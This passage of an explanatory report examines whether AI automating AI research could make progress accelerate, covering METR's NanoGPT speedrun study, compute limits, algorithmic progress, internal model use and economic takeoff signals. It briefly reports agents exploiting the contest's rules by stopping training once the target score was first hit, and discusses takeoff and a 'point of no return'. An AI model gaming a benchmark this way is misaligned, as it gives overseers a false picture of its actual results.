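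As of March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty valued a single jump at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. One of their examples is an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who let an agent work for about two days on the code for training a small language model. The agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy said he had missed these improvements when he tuned the code himself, but that none of them was groundbreaking.

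Tadepalli objects that the apple-picking model treats AI labour as abundant and so ignores efficiency. The model also covers only what agents do by themselves. If AI also helps people reach the higher branches faster, progress would not return to its old pace after each jump.

### What agents achieve alone

In July, METR (2026) published a study that tried to measure how far agents get before they run out of improvements. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. The contest's training runs are tiny compared with those of leading models, but some of its ideas carry over. For example, companies later used Muon, a training method from the contest, in much larger models. In an earlier note,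 METR (2026) graded the contributions by how non-obvious they were and put Muon in the highest category.

The study measures the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value on smaller budgets and people on larger ones. Unlike the time horizon, the expenditure horizon includes the cost of running experiments as well as labour.

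To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model judge the effort behind every contribution. A 1% speed-up took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The true cost may be much higher, because one contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, compared with the 1,650 hours METR estimated for everyone's work on the contest.

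METR then gave six AI models the record-holding code from March 2026, up to $10,000 each, and 32 chips for their experiments. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their code. GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, equivalent to one or two human contributions. Based on METR's estimate of human costs, people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000.

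The expenditure horizon was about $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8, but these figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. The horizons rise to $9,400 and $14,400 if people need $10,000 for each 1%, and fall below $200 if they need only $1,000. The size of the agents' speed-ups is firmer evidence because METR measured it directly.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the two models' changes and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to accept. Those ideas accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He was most impressed by GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the model being trained, which GPT-5.5 found by studying how long each training step took. But he described most of the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, largely by varying the same few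 settings. Some changes exploited the rules, for example by stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target score.

Several features of the test could have held the agents back. The starting code already included some improvements found by AI, so other agents had probably already made some of the easiest improvements. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better set-up would have made them cheaper, though it doubts that this would have raised the maximum speed-up. On the other hand, the agents might have had an unfair advantage from training on this contest, as OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on it.

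A 1.5% speed-up is a tenth of the 15% gain in algorithmic efficiency that corresponds to one ECI point in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. A company could use agents on many other parts of its training system, and the gains might add up. But if agents run out of ideas as quickly elsewhere, their work alone would not keep the loop going.

Agents look stronger on other tests, but unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models generally beat people given eight to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but rarely succeed at complex debugging. When Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff about Mythos Preview, four thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it.

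METR's test also gives little evidence about people and agents working together, which is how most AI research now happens. A researcher could choose a promising direction and leave the tuning to the agent, and the pair might do better than either alone. Measuring this would take a controlled experiment, and METR's earlier trials show that these are hard to run.

The results may already be out of date. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, Opus 5 scored 30.2%, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. If a similar jump carried over to the speedrun, Opus 5 would find a new batch of improvements in the same code. The apple-picking model predicts such a batch for any more capable AI. The loop would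 sustain itself only if each batch were also large enough to make the next one larger.

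## Whether software can keep improving without more computing power

Experiments made up most of the cost in METR's speedrun study. A company with millions of AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips would have the same problem on a much larger scale, because it would have far more ideas than it could test. For progress to keep accelerating through software alone, better algorithms, data and code would have to make up for the lack of new chips. The new algorithms would also have to work without ever-larger training runs, and each new generation of AI would have to arrive soon enough to matter.

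### Compute for experiments

Researchers who are short of chips can plan experiments more carefully, run only the most promising ones, or test an idea on a small model and extrapolate to a large one. If these methods work well, labour and experimental compute are substitutes, and a huge AI workforce could keep making progress on the same chips. But if every idea eventually needs a large test, labour and compute are complements, and extra researchers soon have little to do.

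The table shows how much total research effort rises when AI labour grows but experimental compute does not, for three values of the elasticity of substitution. Labour starts with a weight of one third and compute with two thirds, as in the earlier examples.

| Growth in AI labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 1.5 | 10 | 170 |
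| 1,000,000 times | 1.5 | 100 | 170,000 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, research effort can never rise by more than half, no matter how many AI researchers the company runs. At 2.58, effort grows almost in proportion to the workforce once the workforce is large.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. Computing power became much cheaper over that decade relative to researchers' wages, so if laboratories can easily use one in place of the other, they should have bought far more computing power per employee.

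The data are thin, with 27 observations that each cover one laboratory in one year. The headcounts include all staff, not just researchers, and many of the wages are estimates from job adverts and salary websites. No laboratory publishes its research compute year by year, so Whitfill and Wu estimated how much compute each one used to train its models and took a third of that, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Josh You's estimate for OpenAI that year implies a ratio of nine to one instead. The size of the ratio doesn't affect the elasticity if it stayed constant, but a change over the decade could distort the results.

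Whitfill and Wu analysed the data in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured compute in raw units, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that a laboratory buys six times as much compute per employee when the relative price of labour doubles. When they instead measured compute in experiments close to the size of the leading models, the elasticity was -0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

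An invented example shows how the same data can support both answers. Suppose the price of a unit of computation falls from $1 to 10 cents, while the largest training run grows from 100 units to 10,000. A full-size experiment then costs $1,000 instead of $100. Suppose also that laboratories spend a growing share of their money on compute. If we count units of computation, they are spending a larger share on something that got cheaper, which suggests that it can replace labour. If we count full-size experiments, they are spending a larger share on something that got more expensive, which suggests that they can't do without it.

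The raw-compute version uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changed its estimate, which should not have happened if it were the right model. The version based on large experiments depends on how many full-size experiments a laboratory can run, and that number never changes in these data because research compute is always a third of training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true number did change. They also co-wrote the September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive.

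Eth and Davidson's Forethought report suggests that better algorithms could ease the shortage of computing power. In the past, they have reduced the computing power that experiments need, so the same chips could run more and more of them. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a company can match last year's best model with a tenth of the compute. But its best model will have improved too, and a full-size experiment will still need as many chips as before. Whitfill and Wu therefore assume that better algorithms do not increase the number of experiments a company can run near the frontier.

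This workaround depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from a model trained with a thousandth of the compute, they can run a thousand useful experiments with the compute that one full-size experiment would take. AI systems that could extrapolate better than people would relieve the compute shortage, even if they were no better at anything else.

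### How limited compute changes r

The elasticity of substitution determines how high r has to be for progress to keep accelerating. If it is above one, r must be above one, as before. If it is below one, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, a fixed team of people could set off the acceleration without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

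If the elasticity is exactly one, the function is Cobb-Douglas. More AI labour then always helps, but compute stays fixed, so we have to multiply r by labour's exponent before comparing it with one. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute made up about two thirds of research spending, which leaves labour an exponent of one third. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues rely on then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth since late 2022, with compute spending rising about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. This gives an r of just under one before the adjustment and about 0.3 after it.

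The size of the cut depends on labour's power. With Ryan Greenblatt's suggested value of 0.55, the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.7 and 1.0, so at most they reach the threshold of one. Davidson and Houlden's estimate could stay above one even after the threefold cut, because they had raised r to 4 before allowing for a fixed supply of chips. They raised it largely because they counted gains in capability as well as efficiency. The case for the software-only path therefore depends heavily on how much research gains from more capable models, which is harder to measure than efficiency.

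Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data, and recommend experiments. A company could give its researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. It could also test how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Few organisations could afford to test this at the scale of the leading models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labour on each project instead of the number of people.

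### Algorithms that need larger training runs

Past AI progress offers some evidence on whether small experiments are a good guide. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the training efficiency of language models rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which discoveries were responsible. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance.

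Gundlach and colleagues found far smaller gains than they expected. Most of the changes saved less than half of the compute. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7 times, but some of the improvements overlap. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, including better data, raised the total to about 76-fold, which still left a gap of nearly 300-fold.

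Much of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Today's language models use the Transformer, a 2017 design that replaced an older kind of neural network, the LSTM. In the experiments, the Transformer was about eight times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a fairly low standard of performance, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher standard that takes more compute. If that trend holds at larger scales, the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient at the scale of 2017 training runs and at least 352 times as efficient at the scale of 2023 runs.

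Another gain that depends on scale came in 2022, when researchers corrected the accepted rule for dividing a larger training budget between a bigger model and more data. The correction produced about a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scale. Measured in doublings, the Transformer and the new rule account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The post-2017 refinements to the Transformer that they tested helped by about the same factor at every scale.

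These figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had only 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent much more time learning to scale up Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress even if the estimated difference in scaling is off by 25% in either direction. But the analysis stops in 2023 and leaves out newer sources of progress, such as training models to reason at length before they answer.

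If an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, measured progress can continue even when researchers discover nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that all use the same algorithms but train on more and more compute. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a slightly simpler Transformer, because they are twice as efficient as that Transformer at every level of compute. This is a problem for estimates of r that divide growth in efficiency by growth in research effort, because some of the growth in efficiency may have come from buying more chips. That part of the growth would stop if labs could no longer get more chips.

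Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how this could end a software-only acceleration. Most models assume that capability is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, C = A × T, so a tenfold improvement in algorithms always makes AI ten times as capable. They contrast this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here "min" means the smaller of the two quantities. Suppose training compute is 100 and algorithmic quality is 20, so capability is 20 × 100, or 2,000. If AI researchers raise algorithmic quality to 100, capability rises to 10,000. If they then raise it to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000, because the company lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. If the company then doubles its training compute to 200, capability rises to 40,000. In this case, automating research would bring one large jump, and further progress would require more chips.

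A fixed supply of chips can still be large, however. If researchers in 2012 had had the computers of 2023, the Transformer would have given them its full advantage as soon as they invented it. The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues therefore does not show that a company with a fixed but very large stock of chips would see only the modest gains of their small models. Their evidence shows that such a company could not count on old discoveries becoming more valuable each year, as they have until now.

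Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because compute was growing. Researchers had little reason to look for ways to get more from a fixed amount of compute when they would have several times more the next year. An AI workforce with no prospect of more chips would look for different improvements, as university researchers with small budgets already do to some extent.

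Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun made training more than 20 times as fast on the same eight chips, which is some evidence that software can keep improving without more computing power. But some of their improvements came from tuning the code to one small task, and they could borrow ideas from researchers with far more compute. It is unclear how long a company could keep up such a pace with its largest models.

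The shortage of experiments is also worse when an algorithm's advantage appears only in large training runs. The algorithm will look unimportant in small experiments, and researchers may drop it. It could even do worse than its rivals in small runs and better in large ones. A company short of compute may therefore be least likely to recognise the most valuable discoveries.

Data could be a further limit. Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, and if good data comes mainly from people and the outside world, software would be harder to improve without more computing power. But Ho and colleagues argue that most new algorithms help models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less likely. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the text used in the first stage of training probably gives a one-time gain, but that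 AI could help design new tasks and environments for later stages. This is easiest where a computer can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics. AI may find it harder to produce data on skills that are hard to describe or score.

### How long each generation takes

Even with enough compute and data, a better AI system can't contribute until someone has built it. The equations behind r leave out this delay because they model progress as continuous, with each small gain immediately speeding up the next. Ord argues that this makes a vertical asymptote, where capability rises towards infinity by some fixed date, look too easy to reach.

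Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows each year by an amount equal to its square. If it grows continuously, it reaches infinity after one year. Now suppose a new system arrives only once a year, and capability stays constant in between. Capability is then 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and more than three million after five. It grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

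If each generation takes at least some minimum time, the company can complete only a finite number by any given date, and each makes only a finite improvement. To reach a vertical asymptote, it would have to complete infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the time per generation would have to shrink fast enough. If the first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into 24 months. If they take 12 months, then 6, 4, 3 and so on (12 divided by the generation's number), the total time grows without limit. The first ten take about three years and the first hundred about five.

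Ord proves that capability can have a vertical asymptote only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit. The size of each improvement matters little. Adding the same small amount each generation is sufficient if generation times shrink fast enough, but if they don't, even very large improvements won't produce an asymptote.

Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without ever approaching an asymptote. In the continuous equations, this happens only in a narrow range of cases, such as when each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers, perhaps because they benefit slightly from one another's work. Ord argues that faster-than-exponential growth normally takes this form once the model allows for separate generations. The table for r = 1.2, in which all the doublings fit into 15 months, therefore describes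 only an early stretch of such growth.

For this reason, a forecaster can't tell from rising growth rates or shrinking doubling times whether AI is heading for an asymptote. If a measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, this would suggest an asymptote under the standard model, but Ord points out that the pattern could continue indefinitely without reaching one. In the example with one new system a year, the doubling time falls towards zero because each generation brings more doublings than the last, but the generation time stays at a year. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

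Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum. Some improvement loops are very short, since an AI agent can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but those improvements soon run out if the model itself stays the same. Developing a better way to train a model from scratch takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's chips could take decades. Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up as AI shortened the generation time, settle into a faster exponential once that time reached its minimum, and finally level off.

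The main way to get around long training runs is to use some of the software gains to shorten them. Suppose a company's training run takes four months and its software becomes four times as efficient. The company could train a much more capable model in four months, or it could cut the run to two months and still have twice the effective compute of the old run. Eth and Davidson suggest that the company could keep shortening its runs this way. Davidson and Houlden tried a similar approach in their simulation and found that it hardly changed the results.

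Developers can also improve a model after the main training run. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis which found that one such improvement often raised performance in a particular field as much as using at least five times the training compute would. These improvements could let a company make several rounds of progress between full training runs.

Ord doubts that either approach could continue indefinitely, and Eth and Davidson don't claim that it could. Forecasts depend on how short the time between generations can get. If a new generation arrives every six months and triples the efficiency of AI software, the software becomes nine times as efficient in a year. If a new generation arrived every month instead, software would become about 130 times as efficient in a year, even if each generation brought a gain of only 50%.

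Ord's result therefore rules out an outcome that hardly anyone expected, but still allows dangerously fast progress. He notes that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. The limits on experiments and on scale are more serious obstacles to the software-only path, because either could stop the acceleration before generation times came close to their floor.

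### Growth through revenue and chips

If software can't sustain the acceleration by itself, AI companies will need more chips. More capable AI can help to pay for them, because it earns more revenue and attracts more investment. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek modelled these wider loops in their 2026 working paper, and Cunningham and colleagues adapted the result to AI companies. In their version, progress accelerates by itself if the combined strength of three loops is above one:

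1. More capable AI discovers better algorithms, which make the next AI more capable.
2. More capable AI brings in money for training compute and data, which also make the next AI more capable.
3. More capable AI brings in money for experiments and for running AI researchers, which lead to better algorithms.

Because the strengths add up, the total can pass the threshold even if the software loop is too weak to do so on its own. In the earlier calibration, each extra point on the ECI raised research productivity by about 9%, but a self-sustaining acceleration needed 15%, so the software loop has a strength of about 0.6. Suppose, for illustration, that each point also raised a company's chip budget by 5%. A 5% increase in training compute provides about a third of the next point, which adds 0.33. If compute makes up two thirds of research effort, the same increase in research compute adds about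 another 0.2. The total is just above 1.1, so progress would accelerate. With the more cautious estimate that each point adds only 3% to research effort, the total is about 0.7, and progress would not sustain itself.

Nobody has good estimates of how much an improvement in AI adds to revenue or to the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues list five extra elasticities that researchers would have to measure, and leave the full estimate to future work. In the second loop, AI that earned enough money to pay for larger training runs could keep growing more capable through those alone, even if it contributed nothing to research.

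These loops are slower than the software loop, and they can fail for reasons unrelated to AI research. According to Economist figures quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The cost of further growth could also eventually become too large a share of the economy.

For forecasters, the main difference is how much they could observe. A software-only acceleration could happen almost entirely inside one company. An acceleration that depends on new chips has to leave public evidence, because customers or investors must provide the money, the company must order the chips, and someone must build and power the data centres. These economic signs would be part of the process that produces transformative AI, so they would not have to come after the acceleration in research.

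A boom in data centres could come before AI speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. Investors can therefore fund a large expansion because they expect AI to speed up research. The boom would then show what investors believed about research uplift, which is weaker evidence than measuring the uplift itself.

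The real world will probably fall between the two cases. Eth and Davidson hold the stock of chips fixed to simplify their analysis, but they expect it to keep growing in practice. Over a few months, a company's chips may change little, so a burst of progress from software could begin and end before outsiders noticed. Over several years, software and chips would both contribute, and a forecaster who watched only research uplift would miss much of what drove progress.

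## Whether AI laboratories feel the effects before the wider economy

Research uplift can give early warning only if it appears inside AI companies before AI's effects appear elsewhere. That might happen because AI learns to do AI research before it learns most other jobs, or because AI companies start using new models before their customers do.

### Why AI might take over AI research early

AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, so an agent can write the code for an experiment, start the training run and read the results. An agent that helps run a hospital or a building site soon needs a person to do physical work.

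Agents can also check much of this work quickly. If an agent changes how a small model trains, it can often find out within hours whether the change helped. The company can then use thousands of such results to train the next agent. A lawyer, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a contract holds up in court. This speed advantage is smaller for ideas that only large training runs can test.

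Chan and colleagues add that nobody has better data on AI research than the companies that do it. The people who build a model also use it, so they notice its mistakes and can try to correct them in the next version. To automate accounting, they would first have to learn what accountants do. Automating their own research is also more valuable to them, because a company that gets ahead can use its lead to improve everything it sells.

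Programmers at a bank also work on computers and run automated tests, so some of these reasons apply to software work in general. AI companies differ mainly in how well they know the work and how much they stand to gain.

Language models sped up other kinds of work before AI research. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 study in which customer-service staff resolved 14% more issues an hour with an AI assistant. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that ChatGPT reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20% to 50%. Yet as late as February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made AI researchers faster. AI companies may still be the first to hand over most of a demanding job to AI, which matters more to the forecasting argument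 than who first saved a little time.

### How soon developers use their own models

Staff at an AI company can use a new model before their employer has finished testing it. They don't have to negotiate a contract or decide whether to trust an outside supplier with their data. The company also pays only what the model costs to run, not the price it charges customers. In McKinsey's latest annual survey, about a fifth of respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026).

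AI companies need few outsiders' approval to use their own models internally. Kwon and Casper (2026) find in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that current rules cover this use incompletely, partly because they don't clearly distinguish exempt "research" from regulated "deployment". A company could therefore use a model throughout its research operation and still describe that use as an experiment.

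The available evidence suggests that AI laboratories have a head start of weeks or months with their new models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes this as normal at leading companies and reports that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) adds that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before release. OpenAI held GPT-4 for six months, but it says it spent that time on safety research, risk assessment and further development, so the delay does not show how much the model helped its researchers.

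Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to URIBurner's summary (2026), rather than the report itself, the companies shared their best internal models, and none was significantly more capable than the best models that developers had publicly documented by 19 May. Any lead these internal models had in February and March had therefore mostly disappeared within about three months. However, a company can document a model without releasing it to the public.

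A head start of a few months can't put uplift years ahead of AI's wider effects, but it would matter much more if research accelerated. At ten times the old pace, six weeks would bring more than a year of progress.

Companies might also keep their best research models to themselves for longer. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected this, and only a fifth expected public release. One participant thought a company might sell only cheaper models that it had trained to imitate its best one. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a wide gap between internal and public models would make it harder for society to understand and react to AI. Such a gap would also make uplift a much earlier sign, but only for people who could see the uplift.

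For now, the larger difference is in how heavily people use the models. The median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day by August 2026. The business executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed the previous winter used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Executives are a poor comparison for programmers, but their staff would need to use AI far more than the executives did to match OpenAI's researchers.

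### How far the effects have spread

The share of US businesses that use AI rose from 5% in February 2024 to 18% in December 2025, according to a Census Bureau survey, and would reach 21% within six months if firms followed their plans. Other surveys give much higher figures. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that 69% of firms were using AI. In McKinsey's survey, from May and June 2026, the figure was 89%.

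These surveys ask different questions of different businesses. A corner shop has the same weight in the Census figure as a large manufacturer. Weighting firms by number of employees raised the February 2024 estimate from 5% to 9%. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, and such organisations tend to adopt AI sooner.

Far more executives report using AI than report effects from it. Yotzov and colleagues found that 89% of executives saw no effect from AI on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% saw none on employment. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or 2.25% in the United States.

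Tinkoff and colleagues found a similar gap between using AI and profiting from it. The share of large organisations using AI agents beyond the pilot stage rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of all respondents who credited AI with any contribution to operating profit stayed at 37%. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

AI companies have a similar gap, so comparing the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with national productivity statistics would be misleading. A fairer comparison uses final results on both sides. AI speeds up progress at Anthropic by perhaps 7% to 53%, while executives elsewhere expect a 1.4% gain in sales per employee over three years. AI companies are still ahead, but by much less than the fourfold figure suggests.

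The executives' forecast could be wrong in either direction. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, about twice as many respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year as later reported that it had. But the executives made their forecast before agents' work grew rapidly at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, and their own firms may yet see similar growth.

National statistics show no clear transformation either. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators, mostly for the US economy. The lab compares each indicator with the range it would expect if the indicator had stayed at its 2010 level apart from normal fluctuations. A value in the top fifth of that range counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one in the top twentieth counts as strong evidence.

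| Rating on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; two measures of capital's share along supply chains; energy consumption |

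Six of the 12 indicators reached at least the mild level, compared with the two or three expected by chance. But both "strong" indicators were already rising long before modern AI, and the lab's method deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. The three indicators that measure growth directly are all neutral, and the lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

Interest rates could rise before productivity does, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and so demand a higher return. Higher rates could therefore serve as an early warning, but they also have other causes, such as heavy government borrowing.

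### How long earlier technologies took

Sytsma describes how slowly earlier technologies raised productivity. American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, but productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s. Early adopters replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else as it was. The large gains came when factories rearranged their floors, which they could do because each machine could have its own motor. Businesses invested heavily in computers in the 1970s and 1980s, but the surge in productivity came in the late 1990s.

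Part of the delay comes from how statisticians measure investment. They count $100 million spent on a factory as investment, but if a company spends the same amount developing an AI model, redesigning its work and retraining its staff, they treat much of the money as a running cost. Measured productivity can therefore stagnate or fall while companies prepare for a new technology, then rise later when the preparation increases output. Economists call this the productivity J-curve.

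AI may spread faster than electric motors did, because a company can start using it over the internet. But most companies, including AI companies, would still have to reorganise their work to get the full benefit. AI companies may do this sooner because their staff understand the models and many of their tasks are already in code.

Because of these delays, uplift can easily come before a rise in measured productivity. The gains in customer service also came before any clear rise in national productivity, but people don't generally treat them as a sign that an industrial revolution is coming. Uplift is a useful early sign only if it comes before other things forecasters could watch, such as investment and sales.

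Investment had already risen sharply by 2025. Sytsma cites an estimate that spending on AI, especially on chips and data centres, contributed more to US growth that year than all consumer spending. He also reports that capital deepening, which means giving workers more or better equipment, has added about 0.9 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth since 2023, up from about 0.3 in the 2010s. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and equipment don't explain, improved only modestly. So AI has affected the wider economy through spending, but has not yet clearly made it more efficient.

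### The case for broad automation first

Epoch AI argues that automation of ordinary work will come before the full automation of research and will matter more. Its first reason is that research contributes little to growth. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Research funded by private firms contributed about 0.2 percentage points of this, and Epoch AI estimates that publicly funded research contributed about as much again, which brings the total to about a fifth of the growth. Capital deepening accounts for around half, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

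In the US economy, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. Epoch AI thinks this is around five times the effect of 1% more research. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Much of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that paid for it, so a company with a very capable AI system would usually earn more by using it for ordinary work than for research.

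The estimate of one fifth may be too low. Companies buy new equipment partly because research has made better equipment possible, so some of the growth from capital deepening also depends on research. If all of it did, research's share of labour productivity growth could be closer to a half, its share of total factor productivity growth in Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI also accepts that estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply a larger effect for research, about half the effect of labour.

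The value of an activity is a poor guide to when AI will take it over. AI companies employ so few researchers that they could automate all their research without any visible change in national employment. They might do so early because it would give them an advantage over their rivals, even if most of AI's eventual value comes from its use in offices and shops.

Epoch AI's argument about skills bears more directly on whether AI laboratories feel the effects first. Epoch AI went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six, including just one of the five most important. It then had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and found that much of the work requires someone to be physically present or to manage a complex project on a computer. An AI system that could coordinate with colleagues and see a project through over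 months could probably already do many routine jobs.

AI research needs few physical skills, so it avoids part of this objection. But it requires running long projects, which agents have become much better at since GPT-4.5. AI companies seem to have benefited first. By August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, while most respondents to McKinsey's survey still saw no effect on operating profit that summer. So far, this fits the order Chan and colleagues expect better than the one Epoch AI expects. But Epoch AI's prediction concerns AI that can replace researchers completely, which no company has yet. By the time one does, Epoch AI expects widespread job losses to have changed public opinion about AI.

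### Economic growth as a test

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a way to tell whether powerful AI was arriving gradually. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, he expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% in recent decades.

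Christiano reasoned that a worse version of a powerful AI system is easier to build and would have almost as much impact. People would therefore build the worse version first, and it would change the economy before the better one arrived. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, since a weaker system could also improve itself, but more slowly. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

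Even a takeoff that is gradual by this definition might give little warning. A reply to the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI can do any work people do and AI output triples every year. The table shows this example with human output fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
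| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost doubles over the first four years, and adding ordinary growth in human output would take it past double. It then doubles again in the fifth year. But growth looks nearly normal in the first year and doesn't reach 20% until the third, only two years before the one-year doubling. Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a gradual takeoff that reaches its fastest stage around 2030.

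The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to using economic growth as a guide at all. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that forecasters should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two could depend on different capabilities and follow them after different delays, so there is no strong reason to expect them at the same time.

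He gives several ways the point of no return could come first. An AI system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace many workers, but it could still be worth the price as a political adviser. Rival governments might keep their best systems secret instead of selling them. Research could also move so fast that researchers make several better inventions, including a dangerous one, before the first has spread widely enough to raise growth.

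Kokotajlo supports this with a historical example. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, yet world output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on such comparisons, and accepts that the point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth or years after it.

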